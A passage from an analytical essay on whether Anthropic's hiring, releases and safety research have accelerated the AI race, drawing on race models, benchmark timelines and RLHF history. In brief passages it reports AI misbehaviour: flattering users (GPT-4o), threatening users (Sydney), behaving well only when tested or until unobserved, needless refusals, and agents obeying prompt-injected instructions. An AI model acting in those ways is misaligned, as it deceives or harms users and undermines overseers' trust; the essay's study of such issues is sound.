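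The other model uses the number of experiments a lab can run at close to the size of its largest AI models. Those experiments became more expensive as the AI models grew. With this model, the estimate is −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. A true value of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing unless the lab can also run more large experiments.

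Whitfill and Wu don't know which model is right, and their data are weak. They had to assume that every lab in every year used a third as much computing power for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments accounted for 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, which is hard to reconcile with that assumption.

If chips are scarce, a researcher who declines a job also leaves chips for someone else to use. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) shows how quickly a lab can reassign them. In August, the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. Over the next week, the computing power allocated to Astra's reinforcement learning fell by 59%, but an increase for other models offset about 85% of the drop. A lab would probably reassign a missing researcher's chips too. It would then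 lose only the difference in value between that person's experiments and the next best ones.

### What AI agents change

AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, now do a lot of the work that a new engineer might once have done. OpenAI estimated that its research organisation used 3.1 workdays of agents' time for every workday of human labour in mid-August.

In November OpenAI published a second report, on which research tasks agents do well. In October, agents working without human help completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. The agents' success rate was 79% at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

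An engineer who mostly monitors training runs has become much easier to replace, but a researcher who is good at deciding what to try may have become harder to replace, because agents can now carry out more of that person's ideas. The September report says that people still set OpenAI's research priorities and that very little of what agents wrote was high-level planning. Over the previous six months, a person had to step in at least once in more than half of the agents' successes on four- to eight-hour tasks. OpenAI expects the work that is hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the main bottleneck.

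Agents may also reduce the elasticity of progress to human labour. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users at OpenAI run up as much as $23,000 a day in agent costs. At that rate, a working year would come to nearly $6 million. If elasticities follow shares of spending, one more average hire matters less as agents take up more of the research budget. The lab would still depend heavily on the few people whose judgement agents can't yet match.

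A hire's effect could also grow over time, because better models help researchers build the next ones. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that this loop would keep accelerating without more people or chips only if each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many tests of AI, made research 15% more productive. Their estimate for recent models was 9%, based on a survey of Anthropic's engineers that probably overstated how much the models helped. The figure has been rising, but while it stays below 15%, a few hours saved today might grow somewhat but shouldn't lead to ever-faster gains.

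### The safety staff in one company

One more person makes a much larger proportional difference to safety work than to the labs' other work. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* summarises a Bloomberg column in which Parmy Olson counted about 373 full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of more than 11,000 employees. One more safety employee increases that group by 0.27%, while one more person in any other job increases the rest by less than 0.01%. The comparison is crude, because the count doesn't define safety work and many of the other employees do no research, but a safety researcher who switches to capabilities still moves from a small group to a very large one.

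In an online discussion among people who work on AI safety, one participant estimated that Anthropic employs about 55% of the safety talent connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. The estimate gives more weight to people the participant considers more talented, so it is not a share of all full-time safety workers. The participant had made spreadsheets and checked the figure with other people, but gave no list of names or weights. Someone else doubted it, especially if it included non-technical staff.

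Olson's count makes it unlikely that Anthropic employs half of all safety workers, if each worker counts equally. OpenAI had about 200 of the 373 workers counted, so Anthropic could have had at most about 170, even if Google DeepMind had none. That is less than half, even without counting workers at universities, nonprofits and government institutes. Anthropic could still employ half of the most experienced safety workers.

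Counts like these depend heavily on who qualifies, so two very different ones could both be right. In the same discussion, an employee of METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, said that only two or three of its staff had previously worked full-time on technical safety. A critic who looked through METR's staff list recognised about half the names as people who had been around AI safety for years.

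The METR employee also listed, from memory, 30 people at Anthropic who had already spent years on technical safety. Twenty-one of them, including some of Anthropic's founders, had worked on safety at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and nine had come from universities or nonprofits. The employee expected to be wrong about two or so, and thought there might be as many again who were harder to classify.

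If the list is roughly right, rival labs have lost more technical safety researchers to Anthropic than nonprofits and universities have. A researcher who moves from OpenAI to Anthropic doesn't change the total number of people working on safety, but does weaken safety work at the less trusted lab. That could raise the risk of a disaster if the least careful lab is the most likely to cause one. The move matters less if the old employer was already ignoring the researcher's advice.

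Nonprofits and funders lose fewer people but may find each one harder to replace. Open Philanthropy, for example, lost Carlsmith. Experienced people like him are scarce, and they could also start organisations, train newcomers or explain the risks to the public. One participant in the discussion thought founders, generalists and communicators were much more valuable to the field than additional technical researchers.

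The field also loses independent judgement. Employees tend to defer to their employer, and if much of the senior talent works at Anthropic, there are fewer experts outside the company to assess it.

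## Whether Anthropic has made its rivals move faster

The hours or days that a hire saves Anthropic would matter more if Anthropic's progress also made OpenAI and Google move faster. Researchers have modeled mathematically when this should happen, and Anthropic's releases since 2023 give some evidence of whether it did.

### A race in which the fastest team wins

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman imagine n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losers took.

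The number µ sets how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. If µ is 0.1, a highly skilled team can easily lose to a slightly more reckless one. If µ is 5, dropping every precaution makes up for only a fifth of the skill gap between the weakest possible team and the strongest.

The last variable is enmity, e. A team scores 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds. The team doesn't mind who wins when e is 0, and it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

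Suppose two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1 both begin with complete safety, and neither knows how capable it or its rival is. If one team lowers its safety by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 51%, which is worth one point. It also accepts a 1% risk of disaster in the half of all races that it wins, so it loses half a point. Both teams therefore cut safety. As safety falls, winning becomes less valuable because a win is more likely to end in disaster. At s = 0.5 the gain from a further cut equals the loss, so both teams stop there, and whoever wins causes a disaster half the time.

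With more teams or other values, the same reasoning gives s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. Armstrong and colleagues also derive formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Race | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
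| Three teams, e = 1 | 67% | 75% | 75% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Three teams, e = 0.5 | 33% | 63% | 53% |

More enmity always makes the race more dangerous, and more teams usually do. The exception is when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. With µ = 4 and e = 0.5, a third team lowers the risk from 4.7% to 3.1%. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to beat two rivals than one.

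Knowledge is dangerous because it lets teams see when a race is close. If everyone knows everything, the leading team's safety equals its lead over the second team divided by e. As that lead shrinks, the leading team goes from taking every precaution to taking almost none.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about knowledge. It finds that hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices. In the model, two profit-seeking firms can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. The risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits depends on how far the more advanced firm has gone beyond what safety research can handle. If this risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, the leader finds it profitable to wait for safety research to catch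 up. In between, the firms may do either, depending on what each expects of the other.

The two models differ because the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their precautions once, so learning that a rival is close can only tempt them to take fewer precautions. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond when a rival speeds up, so a firm gains more by breaking away secretly than openly. The later model is more realistic on this point because AI companies do respond to each other.

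People also seem to behave roughly as the race models predict. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Those who fell behind chose unsafe development more often, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. If executives react the same way, Anthropic could make a rival less careful just by overtaking it. But the players had no engineers, investors or safety staff to persuade, so the size of the effect in the game is weak evidence of its size in real companies.

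### Adding one careful team

*Racing to the Precipice* assumes that every team has the same enmity toward the others, so a third team is just one more racer and raises the risk in the two-team example from 50% to 67%. Anthropic's founders would object that their company differs from the other racers.

The paper doesn't include a careful team, but its model can be extended to add one with a little more algebra. Suppose a third team takes every precaution whatever the others do, with µ = 1, e = 1 and nobody knowing anyone's capability. Its caution slows it so much that it wins only about 4% of races. The other two teams respond to the extra competition by lowering their safety from 50% to 48%. These effects almost exactly cancel, and the risk of disaster is 49.9%.

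The result depends heavily on how the careful team behaves and whom it competes with:

- If it settles for 60% safety to stay competitive, it wins 18% of races. The others fall to 41% safety, and the risk rises to 56%.
- If it takes every precaution but has a large head start (0.5 added to its capability), it wins 23% of races. The others fall to 38% safety, and the risk is 47%.
- If it takes every precaution and replaces one of the two original teams, the risk falls to 12%. The remaining team no longer faces a reckless rival and chooses 82% safety.

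A careful lab therefore does far more good by replacing a reckless lab than by joining the race beside it, partly because the careful lab has no way to help the others in this model. If it invented a precaution that didn't slow them down, they would all adopt it, and the careful lab could do a lot of good without winning.

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, studies developers that differ in how much they want to win. He assumes that every developer has a product to sell and that the least safe product determines the risk of catastrophe. A careful company that holds back then loses business without making anyone safer, because another company is already taking the larger risk. All developers therefore end up with the same level of safety, and the most reckless developer's preferences determine what that level can be. Critics of Anthropic made the same complaint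 informally in 2024, arguing that safety-conscious people have to make the same decisions as everyone else to stay ahead.

However, Polborn finds that a careful newcomer can still help a little. With more competitors, a developer gains less by cutting corners, since it is less likely to beat all of them. In Polborn's numerical example, the most reckless developer values winning a tenth as much as avoiding catastrophe, and even a small technical advantage usually decides the contest. The risk of catastrophe is then 42% with two developers, 39% with three and 32% with five. These figures describe the safest stable outcome, but an outcome where every developer takes no precautions is also stable.

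*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), which Polborn co-wrote a year later, reaches the opposite conclusion about the number of firms. In its model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, they spend a larger share on speed, so powerful AI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous. Giving each firm more resources also always makes powerful AI arrive sooner. The paper finds that a cautious public entrant can help in some conditions, but one funded by private investors may not behave the same way.

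None of these models settles whether Anthropic has done harm. They do show that the effect of adding a careful lab depends on whether it replaces a less careful one, how much care it gives up to compete, whether it brings new money into the industry, and whether rivals can easily copy its safety methods.

### Labs founded to be safer than the last

Some of DeepMind's founders already feared that advanced AI could be catastrophic when they started the company in 2010. OpenAI's founders started their lab in 2015 because they distrusted DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders started theirs in 2021 because they distrusted OpenAI. Each new lab joined the race without replacing the earlier one.

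OpenAI had tried to guard against this. In its 2018 charter, it promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building AI with roughly human abilities before OpenAI did, it would stop competing with that project and help it. In the race model, this would have turned two teams into one. OpenAI has never invoked the promise for Anthropic or anyone else.

The founding of OpenAI probably sped up its rivals, since GPT-3 and ChatGPT pushed DeepMind and Google further into language models. This precedent counts against Anthropic's defenders, because OpenAI's good intentions did not stop it from speeding up the lab it distrusted. But OpenAI's products took others by surprise, and a later entrant offering a similar product might have much less effect.

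Anthropic's founding also took experienced people away from OpenAI, so at first it may have slowed the leading lab. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* describes this situation quite well, with a fixed group of researchers splitting into two firms that each have a reason to hurry. The description fits less well after 2021, because Anthropic raised money and recruited people that OpenAI might never have attracted.

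Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, continued the pattern in 2024 by co-founding Safe Superintelligence. He said the company would release no products until it had built superintelligence, to protect its research from commercial pressure. A lab like this adds another team to the race but gives rivals no product to respond to. Anthropic sells its models, so it has a much longer record to examine.

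### From the first Claude to Claude 3

Anthropic held back the first Claude in 2022, partly because it feared intensifying the race. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30 of that year, and Google's management declared a "code red" within weeks. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, the same day OpenAI released GPT-4.

An earlier release of Claude might have alarmed Google in the same way. If so, Anthropic's restraint postponed the rush by about half a year. But Anthropic was little known in 2022, and a limited release to business customers might have attracted no more attention than GPT-3 did at first. Anthropic could only delay the first popular chatbot until someone else built one. The episode is good evidence that Anthropic did not start the commercial race of 2023.

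By March 2024, Anthropic was advertising Claude 3 Opus, its largest model, as better than GPT-4 on most common tests. This upset some people in AI safety, who had understood that the company had promised not to push the frontier. One defender argued online that the claims were advertising, and that slightly beating a year-old model on selected tests would hardly speed up the race. A critic replied that rivals respond to how capable a model seems, regardless of what the tests measure, and that early users had found Claude 3 noticeably better.

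Both had a point. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, GPT-4 led its capabilities index for roughly a year after March 2023, longer than any model since. GPT-4's lead therefore ended around the time Claude 3 came out. OpenAI had lost a comfortable lead, and in *Racing to the Precipice* a leader takes fewer precautions as its lead shrinks.

OpenAI released GPT-4o, a faster model also available to free users, ten weeks after Claude 3. The timing could suggest a response, though OpenAI did not say it was one. OpenAI is unlikely to have designed, trained and tested a new flagship model in ten weeks, so Claude 3 probably did not lead it to build GPT-4o, but could have influenced when it released the model and how much it charged.

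The index shows even more clearly how misleading dates can be. Epoch AI estimates that growth in the best score nearly doubled in April 2024. Epoch links the change to reasoning models like o1, which work through a problem at length before answering, and to heavier use of reinforcement learning. But the timing could look like evidence that Anthropic sped up the industry, because Claude 3 had come out a month earlier. Growth in a second measure of progress, the length of the tasks that models can complete, sped up by 40% in October 2024.

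### The coding agents

Anthropic's clearest influence may have been on what its rivals built. In January 2025, three months after Anthropic released a model that could operate a browser, OpenAI released a similar product, Operator. But the press had reported in February 2024 that OpenAI was working on such an agent, so Anthropic's release can't have given it the idea.

In February 2025, Anthropic released an early version of Claude Code, an agent that reads, writes and runs software from a programmer's command line. OpenAI released its own command-line agent, Codex CLI, in April, and Google released Gemini CLI in June. The three products were very similar in form, and both rivals could watch programmers use Claude Code before launching their own. Claude Code therefore probably had some influence on them, although the startup Cognition had already demonstrated a coding agent in March 2024.

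Early products can also make rivals wait. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that the advantage of being first can push firms to deploy AI too early, but also that firms may hold back to learn from a rival's experience. A company that waits can see which features customers like and which mistakes to avoid. Claude Code may have helped OpenAI and Google by showing that programmers would pay for an agent that wrote most of their code.

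Coding agents matter more to the race than most products because labs use them to do AI research. If Claude Code led OpenAI to build a good coding agent three months earlier, OpenAI's researchers had three more months to use it. An employee who worked on Claude Code could therefore have sped up a rival's research without giving away any secrets. The release dates don't show whether OpenAI moved staff or chips to coding because of Claude Code.

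The best-documented cases of a rival hurrying OpenAI involve companies other than Anthropic. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap reasoning model in January 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". That December, after Google's Gemini 3 Pro did well, he declared a "code red" and told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 within two weeks.

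These cases support the critics' argument by showing that a strong competitor can change OpenAI's plans. If OpenAI had already been releasing everything as early as it could, it would have had no releases to move up. The cases also support the defenders, because they show that OpenAI would have had rivals to worry about without Anthropic.

### Mythos, Fable and the Epoch index

For most of the period in which the index rose fastest, Anthropic was not in the lead. ProPakistani, a news site, reported that Claude Fable 5 gave the company first place in June 2026 for the first time in over a year. Its previous lead had come with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024. Epoch's scores show how the lead changed hands in the months before Fable 5:

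| Release date | Model | Company | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 18, 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 153.4 |
| December 11, 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 154.7 |
| February 5, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 155.6 |
| February 5, 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 155.9 |
| March 5, 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 157.9 |
| April 23, 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 161.3 |
| June 9, 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 161.0 |

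OpenAI set most of these records. The gaps are often smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. Epoch's range for Fable 5, for example, is 158 to 169. When Fable 5 came out, Epoch put it a point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro, but in the scores above it is slightly behind. Anthropic and OpenAI also released models on the same day in February. They were clearly watching each other's launches, but both models must have been finished or nearly finished before either company could have reacted.

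The index omits one of Anthropic's most important models of the year, Claude Mythos Preview. The company announced it in April but gave it only to selected organisations because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. A restricted release gives rivals less to copy and puts less commercial pressure on them. Rivals still learn that the capability is within reach, which may be enough to make them pursue it.

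The lead kept changing in the autumn. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reported scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Fable 5.1, though Anthropic still led on software engineering, 167 to 164. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that by October 23, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon was level with Fable 5.1.

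On November 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174. GPT-6 Astra, by then rescored at 169, had held the record. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the five-point gain equals about four months of progress at that rate. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, noted that Fable 5.2 was above the trend that reasoning models had followed before GPT-6 Astra, but called its score "just one data point".

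OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about a week later, and it roughly tied Fable 5.2. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) names them as the top two models on the index. On a separate index, GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second to Fable 5.2 and five points above GPT-6 Astra (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

The November scores are good evidence that the frontier was moving quickly and that two companies were almost level. Anthropic's best model, Fable 5.2, beat the old record by four months' worth of progress. But if Anthropic had never released it and OpenAI had kept to its schedule, a model with about the same score would have reached the public only about a week later. By this measure, the direct harm from releasing Fable 5.2 was limited to speeding up the frontier by about a week.

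The condition about OpenAI's schedule is hard to check. Frontier models take months to train, so the release of Fable 5.2 can't have caused OpenAI to build GPT-6.2 Astra. But OpenAI may have spent the previous year working faster because it expected something like Fable 5.2. In that case the true effect would be much more than a week, but the index would look the same because it has no scores for a world without Anthropic.

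The index also records public releases, but labs use their models internally before selling them. If labs released finished models sooner, progress would look faster for a while even if research had not sped up. Fable 5.2 could also have beaten the trend for reasons unrelated to rivalry, such as more chips, better training methods or help from earlier models.

Prices give a stronger hint of a direct response. With Fable 5.2, Anthropic cut its price to $8 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input and $40 per million tokens of output, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Eight days later, OpenAI charged the same for GPT-6.2 Astra, 20% less than for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI could have been matching Anthropic, since a company can change a price overnight, but it could also have planned the cut because its own costs had fallen. Even a deliberate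 match would be a sign of competition for customers and would not mean that anyone built a model sooner.

Google sped up its releases as well. Artificial Analysis (2026) wrote on November 18 that the company "continues to accelerate its release cadence" with Gemini 4 Neon. But Neon was only slightly more capable than Gemini 4 Carbon, and its main attraction was a lower cost per task. Google could be releasing the same progress in smaller steps. That would still leave less time to test each model, which could add to the risk even if no capability arrived sooner.

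### How distillation spreads frontier work

Anthropic can also speed up a competitor that would otherwise have no way of keeping up. Zarkesh says the company helped China through distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions and tasks and keeps the best answers as training data. The answers may include working code and step-by-step reasoning, which would be slow and expensive to collect from people. The developer needs only access to the product, not the stronger model's weights or any knowledge of how its maker trained it.

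In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. If this is accurate, it is the most direct response by any rival to an Anthropic release. Anthropic wants tighter controls on selling chips to China, so it has a reason to stress the threat, though it can see the traffic on its own systems.

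The index roughly shows how far behind the Chinese companies were. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max scored 153.2 in May 2026, about what Gemini 3 Pro had scored six months earlier. GLM-5.2, from China's Z.ai, scored 152.7 in June, about seven months after Gemini 3 Pro. The gap would presumably be wider without distillation, but these figures can't show by how much. Chinese developers also have their own researchers and can learn from published papers.

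Claude's share of the effect is even less certain, since OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of distilling OpenAI's models too. Distilling Claude helps rivals most where Claude is better than the alternatives, which for much of 2025 and 2026 meant programming. A capabilities researcher who improves Claude's programming may also be helping to train competing models, unless Anthropic's security staff can stop people from copying Claude's answers on a large scale.

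### Whether rivals needed a push

Defenders of Anthropic reply that its rivals already had enough money and motive to move fast. Google made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024, and its managers feared that chatbots would replace its search engine. OpenAI had Microsoft's backing and had said since its founding that it wanted to build AI with human-level abilities. Both also faced competition from each other, Meta, xAI and several Chinese companies.

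The growth of computing power gives this reply some support. Bogaart and colleagues report that the AI computing capacity added worldwide each year grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about two and a half times a year since 2024. Spending grew fastest in the year after ChatGPT, when Anthropic had just begun to sell Claude, and growth slowed as Anthropic became a serious competitor. Anthropic therefore can't be the main reason the race began or companies started buying so many chips.

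But a strong competitor can still affect what a well-funded company does first, how long it tests its models and when it releases them. Altman's promise to bring releases forward shows that OpenAI had some room to speed up in 2025, and the quick succession of coding agents suggests that Anthropic affected its rivals' priorities. It is quite possible that OpenAI and Google would have spent just as much without Anthropic, but put less of it into agents that write software, and so less into speeding up AI research.

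The estimate in the previous section assumed that each day Anthropic saved brought the frontier forward by half a day. The record since 2024 is compatible with much lower figures, because OpenAI led for most of that time and caught up within about a week when it fell behind in November. The record doesn't rule out higher figures either, because nobody outside OpenAI and Google knows how much of their pace is a response to Anthropic. Employees who have worked at both Anthropic and a rival can judge this better than most. A dated memo showing that a rival moved a training run forward because of Claude would be stronger evidence than their judgment.

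## Safety techniques that became commercial advantages

AI labs copy their rivals' commercially successful techniques, some of which began as safety research. The best-known example is a training method that Dario Amodei and other future Anthropic employees helped develop at OpenAI.

### How reinforcement learning from human feedback works

A language model fresh from pretraining only continues text. If someone types a question, it may reply with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the model to give the answers people prefer. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into a model called InstructGPT, in three steps:

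1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, many of them from OpenAI's customers. GPT-3 learned to imitate these answers.
2. The contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of many more requests. A second network, the reward model, learned to give higher scores to the answers they preferred.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusted the language model so that its answers earned higher scores.

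The reward model learns from pairs of answers. For a request x, call the answer the contractor preferred w and the other one l, and let r be the reward model's score. The loss, which training tries to make small, is

loss = −log σ(r(x, w) − r(x, l))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns the difference in scores into a predicted probability that a person prefers w. If w scores two points higher than l, the reward model gives the contractor's choice a probability of 88%, and the loss is only 0.13. If w scores two points lower, the probability is 12% and the loss is 2.13. Training reduces the average loss over all the pairs in each ranking.

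The reward model is an imperfect copy of human judgment, so a language model that pursued high scores alone would find answers that the reward model overrates. The third step therefore includes a penalty for drifting away from the model that came out of the first step. For an answer y, the language model tries to maximise

r(x, y) − β log(p_new(y | x) / p_old(y | x))

where p_old and p_new are the probabilities that the first-step model and the model in training give that answer. If training makes an answer ten times as likely, the penalty is 2.3β. A larger β keeps the model closer to where it started.

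RLHF also made the model worse at some standard tests, such as reading comprehension and translation. Ouyang and colleagues call this an "alignment tax". They avoided most of it by mixing some ordinary text prediction into the third step.

### From InstructGPT to ChatGPT

The contractors preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models were the larger size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. In tasks where the answer had to come from a supplied text, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information about half as often as GPT-3's (21% against 41%). InstructGPT also produced about 25% fewer toxic answers when prompted to be respectful, but it was no less biased.

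A company saves a lot of money if customers prefer a small model to a huge one, because small models cost far less to run. Ouyang and colleagues report that they put helpfulness to the user first in training, and asked contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations. So although OpenAI's alignment team built InstructGPT, they trained it mostly to do what customers asked.

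The work had begun in 2017 with the simulated backflips. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI that year, led a team that applied the method to language models and finished its first project in 2019. Paul Christiano then took over the team, and some of its members began putting the results into OpenAI's products. In late November 2022 OpenAI gave programmers access to a version of GPT-3.5 trained with RLHF, and it released ChatGPT within days. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January, and its analysts could not recall a consumer internet product that had grown faster.

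Labs still train models on human preferences. The episode matters because it is the best-documented case of safety research speeding up the AI race, and because one of the main researchers has estimated how much harm it did.

### Christiano's assessment and the objections

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) defended his part in developing RLHF, two months after ChatGPT came out. He had long expected simple versions of RLHF to have problems with very capable models, because people struggle to judge the consequences of what such models do, and a model might behave well only until it could get away with behaving badly. But before 2017, most researchers he talked to weren't interested in these problems because they thought training on expensive human judgments was impractical. He wanted to get basic RLHF working so that people could study how it fails and build something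 better. Some more ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate in front of a human judge, need the same techniques.

He accepted that RLHF makes AI more useful and profitable, but thought it had sped up progress very little. He believed that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that other developers would have adopted RLHF once it became valuable enough. He also thought it was unwise to slow AI down by keeping it bad at doing what people want. He compared this to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and the public resists new ones.

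In a footnote he added later, Christiano "wildly" guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020, and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. The two guesses are consistent, since a third of a percent of four years is about five days. This speedup is several times the effect estimated for the exceptional researcher in the earlier worked example. Christiano placed himself among the 100 people who had sped up AI the most, but not the top ten.

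In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one critic thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT's success was worth about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. The critic also doubted that others would soon have built RLHF systems, because the only other capabilities-focused lab to have done so was Anthropic, where many of the same people worked.

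Defenders replied that ChatGPT succeeded because it was free, easy to use and designed for conversation, at a time when the public didn't know how good language models had become. They argued that a version trained to imitate good dialogues would have caused nearly the same excitement.

Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, insulted and threatened users in its first weeks in February 2023. The critic cited an outsider's guess that Microsoft had trained it on sample conversations without RLHF, and concluded that the alternative to RLHF was not commercially viable. If the guess was right, the chatbot's behavior is some evidence against Christiano's claim that imitation works nearly as well, but a single hurried product can fail for many reasons.

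The two sides disagreed less about the size of the effect than their tone suggested. The critic estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion would add 2% to 5%. A defender guessed that this would bring powerful AI forward by one or two weeks, and that ChatGPT's release as a whole had brought it forward by one to four weeks. The critic thought each dollar ChatGPT attracted sped up AI three to five times as much as the average dollar, which would raise the estimate of one or two weeks to between three and ten weeks.

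Another critic argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, the safety researchers achieved nothing by doing it first, and if not, they did harm by making AI more capable. The reply was that doing something sooner has both good and bad effects, and people have to compare their sizes. This is right, but it also limits Christiano's defence, because if RLHF was coming anyway, both the benefit and the harm of his work were smaller.

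All these estimates convert money or research effort into time, so they mostly omit competitive pressure, such as the alarm that ChatGPT caused at Google. The first critic saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race much worse. Christiano's estimate of a few days is believable for one researcher's contribution to technical progress, but it mostly omits the damage from alarming a rival. Nobody knows how much of that damage to attribute to RLHF rather than to OpenAI's decision to release a free chatbot.

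### What customers pay for now

*Safetywashing* (2024) proposes a way to judge safety research. If models score better on a safety test because they are more capable, ordinary progress will probably solve the problem, and safety researchers should work on something else. Developers should claim to have improved safety only if they have made a model safer than its general ability would predict. Anthropic's best-known safety techniques differ in how well they meet this standard and in how much customers value them.

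Constitutional AI extends RLHF. The model first learns to criticise and rewrite its own answers. An AI system then does part of the contractors' job by comparing pairs of answers against written principles. Anthropic reported in 2022 that this made a model less harmful and less evasive than RLHF did. When Anthropic launched Claude in March 2023, it advertised that early customers found the model easier to steer and less likely to produce harmful output. The technique also saves money, since a company can change a model's behaviour by editing a document instead of collecting thousands of new human judgments. In the 2026 version of Claude's constitution, Anthropic describes needless refusals as a real drawback, which suits customers and also fits the company's idea of a good assistant.

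Character training, which Anthropic introduced with Claude 3 in 2024, uses a similar process to give the model traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness. The model ranks its own answers by how well they fit each trait and learns from the rankings. Anthropic said the training might make Claude more engaging, but that engagement was not the goal.

Customers pay for a model's personality, but the personality they like is not always a good one. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users excessively, and admitted that it had given too much weight to their short-term approval. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 that August, so many people missed the old model that the company brought it back for paying subscribers. A lab that trains its models for good character will sometimes have to leave out traits that customers like.

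Interpretability researchers study a network's internal activity to work out what it is computing. In 2025 Anthropic used interpretability to check whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved well partly because it recognised that it was being tested. Few customers pay for this directly, but Amodei wrote in April 2025 that Anthropic would try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage, especially in industries that have to explain their decisions. He also urged competitors to invest in it. Goodfire, a startup that sells interpretability tools, raised $150 million from investors in February 2026. The research can also help improve capabilities. In 2022 academics designing an alternative to the transformer tested their ideas on a task based on Anthropic's work on how transformers copy patterns. So far, interpretability has contributed much less to products than RLHF has.

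Resistance to misuse covers two problems, one of which matters much more to customers. That one is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email and an AI agent obeys them. A business that gives an agent access to its files has a strong reason to pay for protection, and Anthropic advertised Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 as harder to trick in this way than any other leading model. Better protection also lets companies hand more work to agents, which brings in revenue for the next model. The other problem is users who want help with something like a biological weapon. Blocking them protects the public but does almost nothing for Claude's paying customers.

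### Safeguards that cost sales

Early versions of Claude had a reputation for refusing harmless requests. Anthropic conceded in 2024 that they often had, and advertised Claude 3 as refusing less. A customer who gets a pointless refusal can switch to a rival within minutes.

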